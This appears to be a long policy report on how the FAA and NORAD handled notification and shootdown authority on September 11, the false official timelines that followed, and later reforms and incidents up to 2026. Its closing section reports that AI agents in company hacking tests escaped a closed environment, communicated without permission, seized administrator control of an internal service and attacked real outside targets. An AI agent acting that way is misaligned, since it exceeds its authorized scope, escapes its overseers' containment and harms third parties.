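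This is a good answer to the objection that the pilots had no permission. Arnold may have had the authority he described, under the rules for an attack on the country. But he was describing an ordinary intercept, in which the pilot flies alongside, tries to get the crew's attention and waits for a response. Eberhart wanted to see a hostile act before anyone fired, because a hijacked plane flying straight and level might be on its way to land, or its passengers might have retaken it, as United 93's passengers were trying to do. These precautions are sensible, but they would have used up much of the 11 minutes.

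The Commission thought it possible but unlikely that NORAD's commanders would have ordered a shootdown without the vice president's authorization. "We are not so sure," it wrote of NORAD's claim that the military would have stopped United 93. The claim warrants stronger doubt than that, because fighters could have stopped the plane only if NEADS had found it almost at once and a general had then decided, within a few minutes and on his own authority, to kill everyone on board.

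Earlier notice would have improved the odds of stopping United 93 far more than a general more willing to order a shootdown. If FAA headquarters had called NORAD at 9:34, when it heard about the bomb threat, NORAD would have had about 40 minutes to respond.

Eberhart made a much broader claim at the hearing. Commissioner James Thompson asked whether fighters could have shot down any of the three planes that hit their targets, given perfect communication and the forces NORAD had at the time. Eberhart said they could have if the FAA had told NORAD as soon as it knew. This cannot be right for American 11. Eberhart said the exercise that morning had allowed crews to take off in six to eight minutes. Even at that pace, and with a call at 8:25, the Otis fighters would have reached New York no earlier than about 8:48, after the plane had hit the North Tower.

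### Four false statements

NORAD's confidence about United 93 came from a false timeline. Arnold and Alan Scott, a retired colonel who had worked at the continental region's headquarters, presented it to the Commission on May 23, 2003. It gave the military 14 minutes' notice of American 77 and 47 minutes' notice of United 93. The Commission's staff later identified four false statements in the testimony:

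| What officials said | What happened | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA reported the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 | Hijackers attacked at 9:28, and NEADS heard at 10:07 | A time that NORAD dropped in 2001 and revived in 2003 |
| The FAA reported the hijacking of American 77 at 9:24 | NEADS heard at 9:34 that the plane was lost, and never that it was hijacked | A log entry about American 11 |
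| The Langley fighters launched against American 77, United 93 or both | They launched because of the false report that American 11 was still flying | The two wrong notification times |
| The military was tracking United 93 and would have intercepted it | NEADS never found it on radar | Unclear, but the 9:16 time made it believable |

The 9:24 error is the easiest to understand. A handwritten NEADS log records the hijacking of an American Airlines plane with the tail number N334AA at that time. N334AA was American 11, and the entry came from the false report that it was heading for Washington. Someone reading the log a few days later would have known that American 11 crashed at 8:46, and could easily have assumed that an American plane hijacked at 9:24 was American 77.

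According to Zinser, an FAA executive made this mistake when he used the log to prepare the agency's September 18, 2001 chronology without checking the tail number. The FAA repeated the time on its website in 2002 and in a written answer to the Commission, which went into the hearing record the day Arnold and Scott testified. The FAA had taken the time from the military's own log, so the two agencies' accounts seemed to confirm each other but were not independent. The FAA removed the error from its website only in the fall of 2004, after the Commission had published its final report and Zinser's office had pointed out the mistake.

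The 9:16 time appeared in a draft press release that NORAD's public affairs office prepared on September 16, 2001. The final release, two days later, replaced it with "N/A" and an explanation that the FAA and NEADS had been discussing both American 77 and United 93 on an open line. The public affairs director later said that he had "lost confidence" in the earlier time but could not remember why. The explanation about the open line was also wrong. The earliest discussion of setting up such a line was at about 9:50, and the line may not have opened until well after 10:00.

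Someone at NEADS had probably found the right time by then. Late on September 16, a general at Arnold's headquarters emailed NEADS to commend whoever had "dug up the requested information from your logs and tapes." He asked which FAA center had called about United 93 at 10:08 and who had reported the crash at 10:15. It isn't clear how 9:16 got into the draft, but within a week of the attacks, NORAD had removed it and had good evidence of when the call came.

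The 9:16 notification time for United 93 reappeared in May 2003, when officials from NORAD's continental region testified to it at a hearing, even though a timeline they had received about a week earlier included no notification time for the flight. At the hearing, Commissioner John Lehman asked why the Langley fighters had flown east over the ocean if they had launched to meet American 77. Marr later suggested an answer in an email to Scott. He wrote that his records showed the FAA had reported United 93 at 9:16, and that he had launched the fighters in case it turned back toward Washington. He said it was "easiest to explain" the launch as a response to American 77, because it would take a long time to tell the public why fighters had gone up against a plane that was flying away from the target.

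Neither version mentioned the false report about American 11, although Marr had approved the Langley launch because of it. NORAD's 2001 release had listed the Langley scramble order at the same minute as the FAA's supposed notice about American 77, which made it look as if the notice had prompted the order. Eberhart gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a similar account in October 2001. Yet at 9:24:39 on September 11, someone at his headquarters had typed into a chat log that the original hijacked American flight was heading for Washington and the Langley fighters were launching.

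Arnold said he had always known the launch was not a response to American 77. When he tried to remember what had prompted it, he settled on United 93. "I was wrong," he told the 9/11 Commission in June 2004, and said he could have been more accurate if he had had the tapes. Commissioner Jamie Gorelick answered that she was holding four logs from military headquarters, all of which clearly recorded the real reason.

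The claim about tracking United 93 is harder to trace, because Wolfowitz made it before NORAD had published any timeline. Marr said in the Air Force's official history of the day that NEADS had received "the clearance to kill if need be" while United 93 was still flying west. At that point NEADS did not know about the hijacking, and nobody had authorized a shootdown. Marr may have confused the plane with Delta 1989, which NEADS did track over Ohio at about that time, but that would not explain his claim about the clearance.

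### What the tapes showed

At the May 2003 hearing, Ben-Veniste asked Arnold and another general, McKinley, whether NORAD regularly recorded its open lines. Both answered, "Not to my knowledge." The Commission's staff then learned from interviews in the field that NEADS had tapes, and the Commission obtained them by subpoena.

Arnold later said he had been told that nobody could play the NEADS tape until a contractor for the Commission's staff succeeded. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Forensic Capabilities and Incident Reporting Related to Air Defense Actions* (2005) partly supports his account. NEADS personnel had run into a problem while transcribing the tapes, and did not use them to reconstruct the day until the Commission's staff had recovered them. But officials also told the inspector general that preliminary transcripts had gone into the 2001 timeline. The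 September 16 email from Arnold's own headquarters had also mentioned tapes, so people who worked for him knew about the recordings even if he did not.

On the tapes, Major Nasypany tells the command room that American 11, "the first guy," is heading for Washington, and he orders the Langley launch seconds later. The tapes are far better evidence of his reasons than anything he or his superiors remembered two years later. Recordings from FAA centers and logs from three levels of NORAD's command also show that the launch was a response to American 11.

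In an interview for CCBJ's *9/11 Commission Monograph Highlights Legal Education At Its Best*, John Farmer called such recordings "the best objective evidence" because memories are tricky. Marr was talking to Nasypany constantly, but the tapes have only Nasypany's side of their conversations, so they are a better guide to what people on the operations floor knew than to what those in the command room were thinking.

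The public first heard excerpts of the recordings at the June 2004 hearing. In 2006 Vanity Fair obtained about 30 hours of them for an article called *9/11 Live*, which brought them much wider attention.

### Two inspectors general

The Commission was about to close and did not investigate whether anyone had lied. In July 2004 its general counsel referred the false statements to the inspectors general of the Defense and Transportation departments.

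Zinser and his staff at the Department of Transportation interviewed 34 people. In August 2006 he reported that he had found no evidence that FAA officials knowingly made false statements or purposely left out accurate information. An executive and a manager had written "N/A" for the time of the FAA's notice about United 93, and said they had not believed they had an accurate time. Zinser found this unreasonable, however, because the correct time, 10:07, was in the same NEADS log they had used for the other three flights and in a transcript from Cleveland Center.

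Zinser considered two other explanations. The FAA officials might have copied "N/A" from a draft NORAD press release that the FAA's public affairs office had obtained. The executive did not recall seeing a draft, and the manager denied it. The officials might also have wanted to hide that the FAA called only after the plane had crashed. He discounted this because the same chronology stated that the notice about United 175 had come two minutes after its crash.

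That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The late call about United 93 was more embarrassing, because the FAA had known about that hijacking for about half an hour, while it had suspected the hijacking of United 175 for only about ten minutes before the crash. An official might have been willing to admit the delay on United 175 but not the one on United 93. Zinser had no evidence of this and could not establish any reason for the omission other than the one the officials gave.

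The Defense Department's inspector general produced two reports. The first, from May 2005, was classified and became public in 2006 after a New York Times records request, according to JURIST (2006). The report examined why the military could not work out what it had done. It explicitly left for later the question of whether officials had intentionally made false statements, although JURIST reported that it had cleared them.

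The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the military's records were poor and that few people had time to study them. Watch centers kept handwritten logs that were sometimes illegible, and the times in them did not always match. After the attacks, commanders were busy running new patrols and treated the history of the day as an extra duty. NEADS reassigned its historian from collecting records to working with the radars. The continental region had to explain what happened, but its staff had no direct access to information held by NORAD's operations center or the NMCC. Their 2003 testimony, which nobody checked, was based on the old press release and their own memories.

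The second report followed on September 12, 2006. The inspector general found "no indication that these statements were intentionally false" and blamed "a lack of capabilities and thoroughness" in reconstructing the response, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *DOD IG Review of Inaccurate 9/11 Related Testimony by FAA and DOD*.

Poor records convincingly explain the 9:24 mistake. They explain much less well why officials revived 9:16 after dropping it, or why no public timeline from either agency mentioned the false report about American 11. That report was on the tapes, in logs at every level of NORAD's command and in the memories of the people who had acted on it.

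### The case for deliberate falsehood

The Washington Post reported in August 2006, in a story excerpted by Scoop, that Commission staff members and some commissioners thought the military had lied. They believed that emails and other evidence gave probable cause to suspect officials of breaking the law by making false statements. The chairman, Thomas Kean, told the paper that the Commission still did not know why NORAD had given the account it did. "It was just so far from the truth," he said. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Belated Revelation*, the members considered going to the Justice Department before they settled on the inspectors general.

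Farmer, among the harshest critics of the official accounts, wrote a memo to the Commission's leaders after the May 2003 hearing. The memo, which Kara quotes in *9-11*, called the public record of the air response "flatly at odds with the truth." Farmer's later book, *The Ground Truth*, develops the charge. Officials had said that the military found United 93 on radar and that a shootdown order came from the president in time to use it. Farmer told CCBJ that virtually none of this was true. In his view, people far lower down had made the critical decisions because there was no time to go up and down the chain of command.

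Farmer also found the timing of the changes suspicious. Emptywheel's *FAA and NORAD Changed Records to Accord with Cheney Lies* quotes a review saying that, by his account, the agencies altered their chronologies only after a White House briefing. The briefing was on September 17, 2001, after NORAD drafted its chronology but before it released the final version. Commissioner Bob Kerrey raised the briefing at the June 2004 hearing. He thought the military had performed well and wondered whether it was "taking a bullet for the FAA" by claiming to have had more warning than it did. Eberhart denied any scheme to cover for anyone.

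There is little evidence that the FAA and the military coordinated their chronologies, although the timing is suggestive. The FAA's September 17 summary, which Zinser attached to his findings, is marked 6:30 a.m. and already omits when the agency told the military about United 93, so the omission probably came before the briefing. Neither inspector general established that FAA and military officials had worked together directly on their chronologies.

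Marr's email is more damaging, because it shows an officer choosing an explanation partly for its convenience. It also suggests that he was sincerely mistaken about 9:16, since he told a colleague in a private message that his records showed that time. Both could be true, because if he already believed the wrong time, he would have had little reason to check it when it also answered an awkward question.

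The evidence does not prove a conspiracy, and it would have been odd for the military to invent a timeline that made its fighters look slow. But the inspectors general were too generous in treating the whole matter as a failure of record-keeping. Officials repeated the claim that the military had known what was happening, and they did not look hard at evidence within their own commands that it had not known.

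### What the false timeline cost

The false timeline made people who had lacked information look as though they had reacted badly to it. It suggested that they had ample notice of both flights, which raised the question of why the fighters had been so slow. Lehman's question about the flight over the ocean was sensible, given that the pilots were supposedly chasing American 77.

The inaccurate accounts also protected the agencies from more important questions. The 9/11 Commission found that they overstated the FAA's ability to give the military timely information and drew attention away from the military's difficulty in getting it. If the FAA had reported United 93 at 9:16, its headquarters would have had no failure to explain. Officials could also assure the public that the military had been ready to protect Washington, although it probably could not have done so with the notice it actually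 received.

According to a Rutgers announcement of his book, Farmer believed the misleading accounts had "set the country up to fail" in future attacks. Someone who believed the 2003 testimony would have asked for faster fighters and more bases, and would have had little reason to ask why nobody at FAA headquarters had called the military.

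## What was changed after 2001 and how the changes have performed

The government began making changes before anyone had established what had gone wrong. Within about two weeks of the attacks, President Bush gave generals the power to order a shootdown, and by early 2002 NORAD had nearly quadrupled its alert bases. The official timeline of the attacks still listed warnings at that time that the military had never received.

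The change that best addressed the real problem began on the morning of the attacks. Steve Culbertson, the FAA's liaison officer at NEADS, learned that the FAA was struggling to reach the military and began looking for a secure phone soon after 9:30. He and Bill Ayers, who managed airspace there for the Defense Department, had a line open by about 10:15. According to Kara's *9-11*, their effort became the Domestic Events Network, a permanently open telephone line on which agencies share reports of suspicious aircraft.

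### One call instead of a chain

The FAA runs the network from its operations center in Washington. According to Government Executive's *Officials cite continued aviation security concerns* (2004), by June 2004 the FAA's major air traffic facilities shared the line around the clock with NORAD, the Secret Service, the FBI, customs officials and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress had created after the attacks. A new FAA policy required air traffic facilities to report a hijacked or suspicious plane directly to the network.

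Under the 2001 procedure, a center's report had to go up to the Pentagon and back down to NEADS. Now the report reaches NEADS in one step, because NEADS listens on the line. On September 11, the Command Center told Cleveland Center that only senior officials could decide to ask for help with United 93. Under the new policy, Cleveland could have told NEADS about the plane without asking anyone. The line also helps centers learn about each other's planes, since each had known mainly about its own. FAA spokeswoman Laura Brown told Government Executive that staff now discussed every incident at the national level and could spot trends quickly.

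Four of the FAA's five earlier notification procedures were still in force alongside the new system in 2006, and Zinser recommended that the agency eliminate any that were inconsistent or duplicative.

The FAA also began recording calls at its Washington operations center, where it had recorded no phone lines before the attacks. Zinser found that by 2006 it was recording most of the lines, including the network, and keeping the recordings for six months, though no written policy required this. The recordings would make it much easier for investigators to check an official timeline. But the FAA still did not record the lines officials would probably use to discuss a shootdown: the priority lines of its administrator, her deputy and the transportation secretary, and the lines for classified calls.

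NORAD gained radar coverage of the country's interior more slowly. In early 2002 its deputy commander, Lieutenant General Ken Pennie, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that NORAD "simply can't connect all the radars." It moved about a dozen portable radars around the country to help answer the FAA's requests and sent some of its air battle managers to work alongside the FAA. By June 2004 the FAA had connected its long-range radars to NORAD's system and was adding the short-range ones near airports. This was an improvement, but NEADS still needs someone to tell it which plane to look for, as it did in 2001, when its radars picked up American 77 but nobody there knew that the plane mattered.

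### Patrols, then fighters waiting on the ground

Operation Noble Eagle, the military's air defense mission, began on September 11 and has continued since. By February 2002 NORAD had 104 fighters on alert, four at each of 26 bases, compared with 14 on the morning of the attacks. Fighters flew constantly over New York and Washington, and on a typical day patrols covered 8 to 12 cities. About 11,000 airmen maintained the planes.

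The patrols could not be sustained for long. They exhausted crews and aircraft, and some estimates put their cost as high as $200 million a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Noble Eagle Without End* (2005). The Pentagon switched to keeping more fighters ready on the ground, with patrols at random times or in response to a specific threat. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Noble Eagle* lists presidential inaugurations, the Super Bowl and United Nations general assemblies among the events that still get air cover. By the end of 2009, pilots had flown 55,000 sorties over the continental United States.

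Very few of these flights had anything to do with terrorism. Between September 10 and October 10, 2001, NORAD scrambled fighters 41 times and diverted patrols 48 times. In the same period of 2000, it scrambled fighters seven times. It scrambled them about 1,000 times in roughly the first three years of the mission. Most of the planes they went to inspect had strayed off course, or their pilots had switched off the transponder or sent the hijack code by accident.

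General Eberhart told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that the new arrangements would have beaten the September 11 hijackers. NORAD would have had "at least 17 minutes" of warning before American 11 hit the North Tower, he said, and its fighters would have been in position to fire for eight of them. For that to happen, the fighters would have had to reach the plane within nine minutes of the warning. Eberhart's own best estimate for getting alert fighters off the ground was six minutes, which leaves three for the flight:

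3 minutes × 9 miles a minute = 27 miles

Otis is 153 miles from New York, so Eberhart's figures work only if fighters are already in the air near the city or on alert just outside it. That was often true in the months after the attacks, when patrols over New York were continuous, but it was much less safe to assume by the time he testified.

The extra bases repaired a weakness, because with more than 30 alert sites a pilot is likely to have a shorter flight to an intercept. Washington benefited most, because the 113th Wing at Andrews took on permanent alert duty. Marc Sasseville recalled in a 2013 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine that experts from NEADS came soon after the attacks to help the wing with its procedures and definitions. When NORAD's official rules of engagement arrived, the wing's officers found them much the same as those they had received from the Secret Service.

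### The generals who could give the order

On September 26, 2001, Eberhart disclosed in an interview that Bush had authorized two Air Force generals to order the destruction of an airliner without checking with him first. Schmitt (2001), in *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets*, reported that they could do so only as a last resort. Such pre-delegation gives a lower official advance authority, under stated conditions, to make a decision normally reserved for a higher one. General Arnold held this authority for the continental United States, Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz for Alaska, and Admiral Dennis Blair, head of the military's Pacific Command, for Hawaii.

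Defense Secretary Rumsfeld said he had written the new rules with General Henry Shelton, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001). The public never saw the text, and officials and reporters described the main condition in two ways. Eberhart said, "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the president." CNN (2001) reported that a general could act only if he had tried the chain of command and could not reach the president or anyone else above him. If the president was on the phone but the plane was two minutes from its target, the general could probably fire under Eberhart's version but would have to get an answer first under CNN's.

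Pre-delegating shootdown authority dealt with one of the worst delays of September 11, when an order from the White House shelter took about 20 minutes to reach NEADS. It also ended the uncertainty over whether NORAD's commanders already had that authority. But it did not by itself improve the information a general would act on. Arnold had no radar scopes on his operations floor, so even if he had given the order sooner than Cheney did, he could have been just as wrong about the plane's location.

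The shootdown order had also failed at its last step, when officers at NEADS could not turn a vague message into instructions for a pilot. The military addressed this with regular practice. About two years after the attacks, Eberhart said that commanders, pilots and air defense crews practiced shooting down a hijacked airliner two to four times a week, according to a news summary by OODA Loop. They also had a way to check that an order was genuine, so that nobody could impersonate the president over the radio.

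The drills were uncomfortable for the pilots. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shooting airliners* reported in October 2001 that 19 of the 20 part-time pilots in the fighter wing at Otis also flew for airlines. They could have received orders to shoot down one of their own company's planes.

The public has seen little of how the rules work in an emergency. The best-documented case came on May 11, 2005, when a two-seat Cessna 150 strayed into the restricted airspace over Washington and got within three miles of the White House. Rumsfeld gave officers the authority to shoot it down if necessary, according to two unnamed federal officials whose account OODA Loop summarized. The event lasted about 11 minutes, and the military never judged the plane hostile. Rumsfeld was reached within minutes, so the decision did not have to fall to a general. On September 11, officials had been unable to find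 him for much of the morning.

NORAD keeps its rules of engagement classified, but it has made public a sequence of steps: try the radio, send fighters to look, fire warning flares, and shoot only if a plane appears to be a real threat, will not respond and is heading for a target. NORAD's conference calls on such events can include anyone up to the secretary of defense. In May 2026, after its pilots intercepted a small plane near the capital, NORAD (2026) repeated its advice that private pilots should switch to an emergency frequency and turn around if fighters appear.

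### The German answer

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into a skyscraper. He landed safely, but the scare helped bring about Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005. The act let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it.

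Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck that provision down on February 15, 2006. One reason was the division of powers, since the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons when helping the German states with a disaster. The deeper reason was human dignity. The judges held that a government treats innocent passengers as objects when it kills them to save people on the ground, and that it may not do so however many lives it would save.

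The court rejected the usual arguments that the passengers are about to die anyway and that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk. It held that a human life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and it called the idea that passengers accept the risk an unrealistic fiction. It also doubted that a minister would know enough, since people on the ground can rarely be certain what is happening in a cockpit and the situation can change within minutes. The ruling left room for shooting down a plane that carried only attackers.

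American officials rely mainly on the first of these replies. Eberhart said a shootdown must prevent a bad situation from getting worse, "because everybody on that airplane will die." People who think the number of deaths matters morally will find the German position hard to accept when a plane with 40 passengers is heading for a full stadium. The court's doubt about the facts is harder to dismiss, and the American record supports it. Cheney mistakenly ordered an attack on a medical helicopter, and United 93's passengers might have retaken their plane.

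The court later softened its first reason, accepting in 2012 that the armed forces could use military weapons inside Germany in an exceptional catastrophe. But in 2013 it ruled that only the full cabinet could authorize this, not the defense minister alone, even in an emergency. The judges required a cabinet decision even though it might not come in time, whereas American officials had delegated the decision to generals because they thought the president might be too slow.

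### Several agencies and no leader

Meanwhile, the American agencies had not agreed on who was running the response. In July 2005, D'Agostino told Congress on behalf of GAO that up to seven government organizations could be dealing with the same stray plane, with none of them in charge (*Homeland Security*, 2005). In Washington, several agencies now shared a room, the National Capital Region Coordination Center. TSA was formally responsible for the room, but its officials said they only settled conflicts between agencies.

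Official descriptions of which agency was in charge also differed. In 2004 the FAA's spokeswoman had said TSA was the lead agency for a hijacking while the plane was in the air, whereas D'Agostino described the FAA as the lead agency once a plane was airborne. The first statement may have been about hijackings and the second about air traffic, but a hijacked airliner involves both.

Secrecy had helped keep the FAA off the Pentagon's conference call on September 11. Four years later, FAA staff told GAO that they could still lose access if a call moved above a certain classification level. They could not dial into a secure conference themselves and had to wait for someone to call them. If the military decided to shoot down a plane, controllers who were not on the call might not know to move other planes out of the way.

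NORAD headquarters also still lacked much of the information its sectors had. Between January and November 2004, NEADS recorded 2,069 cases in which it had monitored aircraft for airspace violations and other activities. Headquarters had information on only 266 of them, or 13 percent. At the FAA, the manager responsible for security operations asked repeatedly for the agency's database of violations before receiving part of it in May 2005. GAO found patterns in the database that could have helped him, including two private planes that were each involved in six violations and 29 airports that accounted for about 30 percent of violations nationwide.

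GAO recommended that the three departments decide how far one agency should lead the response. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security both rejected this, mostly because of concerns about command and control. Officials also defended the existing system in public. A NORAD spokesman said "It's been a success," according to Fox News' *3400 Airspace Violations Since 9/11*.

The military reasonably worried about TSA officials giving orders to fighter pilots, but one agency could run the conference, decide who should be on it and say when responsibility passes from one organization to another without commanding anyone's aircraft. Congress dealt with a related problem in 1958 by creating the FAA, because several bodies shared control of the airspace and none had clear authority. Two years after GAO's testimony, Air Force Magazine (2007) reported that officials still wanted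 a tighter command structure and earlier detection of threats.

### The Kentucky governor's plane

The first serious test of the new system came on June 9, 2004, the day Ronald Reagan's body arrived at the Capitol to lie in state. Governor Ernie Fletcher of Kentucky was flying to Reagan National Airport for the funeral, and his plane's transponder was broken. FAA rules barred such planes from the restricted zone around Washington, but controllers let this one in and labeled it by hand on their own screens.

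The FAA then announced on the Domestic Events Network that the plane's transponder was working except for its altitude reading. Staff at the coordination center used a different radar system, which did not show the handwritten label. They saw an unidentified aircraft approaching the capital and no transponder signal matching the FAA's description. NORAD diverted two fighters from a patrol and scrambled two more, and police evacuated the Capitol.

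Officials outside NORAD said the patrolling fighters never got into position to shoot. The rules of engagement required several conditions to be met first and kept the jets from getting close enough, according to CBS News' *DC False Alarm Worries Officials*. NORAD said the safe landing showed that its procedures worked. The landing is weak evidence of that, because Fletcher's pilot was never trying to hit anything. If he had been, the fighters would probably have been too late, even though they were already airborne.

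The failure resembled the false report that American 11 was still flying. In both cases the FAA passed wrong information to people who had no quick way to check it. In the later case, the new network also spread the mistake to every agency at once. Afterward, the FAA and the coordination center arranged to see the same radar picture, and the FAA gave all controllers refresher training on using the network. It also required every plane entering the zone to have a working transponder that reported its altitude.

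### Northwest 188 and the five-minute rule

Five years later, controllers had the network but did not use it when Northwest Airlines Flight 188 stopped responding. The plane was flying from San Diego to Minneapolis on October 21, 2009, with 149 people on board, when controllers lost radio contact at 6:56 p.m. Central time. They tried repeatedly to reach the crew, and the airline's dispatchers sent at least eight messages. The plane flew past Minneapolis at cruising altitude and was over Wisconsin when the pilots, who had been looking at work schedules on their laptops, answered at 8:14.

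Controllers realized they had lost contact with the flight more than an hour before anyone reported it on the Domestic Events Network. NORAD learned of the problem through that report, at most 18 minutes before the pilots answered. It had readied fighters but not launched them by then. NORAD's commander, General Gene Renuart, said the alert should ideally have come within ten minutes.

This delay was longer than any of the four on September 11, the longest of which was 38 minutes. The controllers had a direct line to the military, a policy telling them to report suspicious flights and eight years of reminders of why the policy mattered, but they had no clear point at which to treat a silent plane as suspicious. Airliners lose radio contact fairly often, and there is always a harmless explanation to try first. Indianapolis Center had made a similar judgment about American 77.

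The FAA's response was to take most of the judgment out of it. From November 2010, facilities had to report a plane to the network within five minutes of its last recorded radio contact. The rule's value is clear from applying it to the four hijacked flights, using the last routine radio calls in the chronology attached to Zinser's findings:

| Flight | Last routine radio call | Report due under the 2010 rule | When NEADS first heard in 2001 |
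|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:19 | 8:37:52 |
| United 175 | 8:42 | 8:47 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51 | 8:56 | 9:34 |
| United 93 | 9:27 | 9:32 | 10:07 |

A report at 8:19 would have been too late to save the North Tower. But if NEADS had reacted at once, the Otis fighters could have been over New York at about 8:51, twelve minutes before United 175 arrived. The report on American 77 would have come before 9:08, the latest it could have come for pilots on ordinary alert to reach the Pentagon in time. These are best cases, because they assume that NEADS would have launched fighters toward the right city after hearing only that a plane was silent. A rule like this also produces many false alarms, and people who hear dozens of them may be slower to act on a real report.

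A later case shows how long an interception can take even when no one on the plane is resisting. On June 4, 2023, the pilot of a Cessna Citation business jet stopped answering controllers at about 1:28 p.m. The plane flew to its destination on Long Island, turned around and flew back over Washington. NORAD sent F-16s at supersonic speed. By its account, they intercepted the jet at about 3:20, nearly two hours after the last radio contact and after the jet had passed over the capital. The fighter pilots fired flares but got no response, and the plane crashed in Virginia, killing all four people on board. It had stayed high and steady for most of the flight, which probably made it look less like an attack, but the fighters would have arrived too late to stop an attack on Washington.

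### The parachute plane of April 2022

On April 20, 2022, police evacuated the Capitol because of a flight that the FAA had known about for almost four weeks. The plane was carrying the Golden Knights, the Army's parachute team, who were going to jump into a baseball stadium about a mile away. FAA's *Attachment A (Timeline) to Re-Validated AAR on Airspace Security Coordination* (2022) reconstructs what happened from recordings and interviews.

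The FAA's team at the coordination center got a copy of the Army's application on March 24. On April 19 its manager emailed his own staff and put the flight on an electronic status board that the other agencies could not open. He would normally have told the other agencies in the room too, but no written rule required it, and this time nobody told them. The plane took off at 6:08 p.m. on April 20. At 6:17 the FAA's coordinator sent a notice to TSA but not to the Capitol Police or the Secret Service.

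The next few minutes went roughly like this:

- **6:26** Police officers on the ground reported a Cessna flying near the Capitol.
- **6:27** The Capitol Police command post called its own officer at the coordination center. He checked with the FAA coordinator beside him and said it was the authorized parachute flight, outside the prohibited area.
- **6:29** The FAA coordinator confirmed with controllers that the plane was alone.
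- **6:30** In a second call, the police commander told his officer that the evacuation had begun.
- **6:49** The police gave the all clear.

The correct answer therefore reached the command post before its commander announced the evacuation. He did not trust it, because his officers kept describing a white and blue Cessna with a red stripe directly over the Capitol buildings, while the radar showed a different type of plane by the river. An attack could have been a minute or two away, so evacuating the building was defensible. The Secret Service looked at the same flight and took no action.

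The police never used the Domestic Events Network, where the controllers handling the flight could have answered them directly. The FAA coordinator also had trouble getting information from the police. After seeing a media report of the evacuation, he twice asked the police officer in the room whether it was true. The officer replied that "they didn't push it out," which the coordinator took as a no. He got a clear yes only on the third try, after an FAA director had called to ask.

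The FAA team that wrote the timeline was reviewing its own agency and had no authority to interview the police. But the team did report the FAA's failures, and recordings confirm what the police command post and its officer said to each other. Some of the times are approximate because the recordings' time stamps were inaccurate. The people who knew where the planes were had been in different buildings in 2001 from the people who needed to know. They were in the same room by 2022, but the warning still failed because they shared such information out of habit and were not required to.

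### A dead hotline and an unheard warning

Since 2025 the main concern in Washington has been collisions. On January 29 of that year, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight hit an American Airlines jet near Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard both. The House Oversight Committee's *The DCA Incident* (2025) found several errors by the helicopter's crew and possible trouble with its radio reception. On May 1, controllers told two airliners to break off their landings because another Black Hawk was approaching the Pentagon. Military controllers had lost contact with the helicopter for nearly 20 seconds, apparently because of a badly placed temporary antenna, and could not reach the tower at Reagan National.

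The hotline between the Pentagon and the tower had not worked since March 2022, when builders working on a new control tower at the Pentagon disconnected it. FAA officials discovered this only after the May 1 incident, more than three years later. Franklin McIntosh, an FAA official, told senators he believed the Defense Department maintained the line, but he also asked why the FAA had not known it was broken and insisted on a repair.

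The Army said there had been no gap because controllers had a backup phone line at a temporary tower. McIntosh agreed that the two sides could still call each other but described that as a last resort. The Army's assurance is hard to accept after May 1, when its controllers needed to reach the tower and failed. The broken hotline probably did not cause the January collision, and the House report does not claim that it did. The September 11 record contains no failure of this kind, in which officials installed a direct line they knew they needed and then nobody checked that it worked.

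The Defense Department hurried to open a new hotline, and the FAA tightened its rules for helicopters around Reagan National Airport. The agency now stops takeoffs and landings whenever a helicopter passes on a conflicting route. Despite this rule, on August 4, 2026, controllers let a jet take off from Reagan National as Marine One was leaving the White House with President Trump on board, and the two aircraft briefly came too close. WTOP News' *Investigators look at why a plane was allowed to take off* (2026) reported that the FAA was investigating by the next day.

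Marine One's pilots are supposed to call the tower three minutes before takeoff. Federal investigators said in a preliminary report that the pilots did call, but tower recordings showed that the controllers never heard the warning, according to CBS News' *Marine One's warning calls before mishap went unheard* (2026). CBS had earlier reported that the tower picked up one transmission and asked the pilot to repeat it because it was "broken and unreadable." Both accounts could be true if the controllers heard a voice but could not make out the message.

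The two sides had met a week earlier because controllers were not getting the three-minute calls, and had agreed that the pilots could relay the warning through a helicopter facility at a nearby base. The relay failed on August 4 as well. In 2001 Boston Center had to hunt for someone in the military to call, whereas these controllers and pilots knew whom to talk to and had a backup plan. They still let the flight go ahead without making sure that the warning had arrived.

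In February 2026 the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso for ten days, then reopened it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed drones belonging to Mexican cartels. News reports citing unnamed officials said instead that the Pentagon had let border officers use an anti-drone laser before the FAA was satisfied that it was safe for airliners. If those reports are right, the FAA closed the airspace because it and the military had not agreed on when weapons could be fired there. The procedure in place on September 11 did not need to cover this because nobody in 2001 expected the government to use weapons routinely in domestic airspace.

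The National Academies' *First Public Meeting* (2026) opened a new study of civil and military coordination around the capital on May 21, 2026, with controllers, airlines and helicopter operators on the program. In November, the Army was planning to resume helicopter training flights near Reagan National, and Virginia's lawmakers were asking why (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Army's plan to resume DCA helicopter training flights sparks concerns*).

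## AI incidents: reporting deadlines and the power to stop a system

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies were measuring how well the agents could hack. The agents were supposed to attack only practice targets in a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and attacked real ones. The break-ins caused no known injuries. As on September 11, they raised the questions of how soon the people who could respond heard about the attack and who had the authority to stop it. The comparison is this report's inference from the records of both events, and neither event's investigators proposed it.

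### Two incidents, as the companies timed them

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, according to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a monitoring alert to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, so they took the service offline and rebuilt it. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

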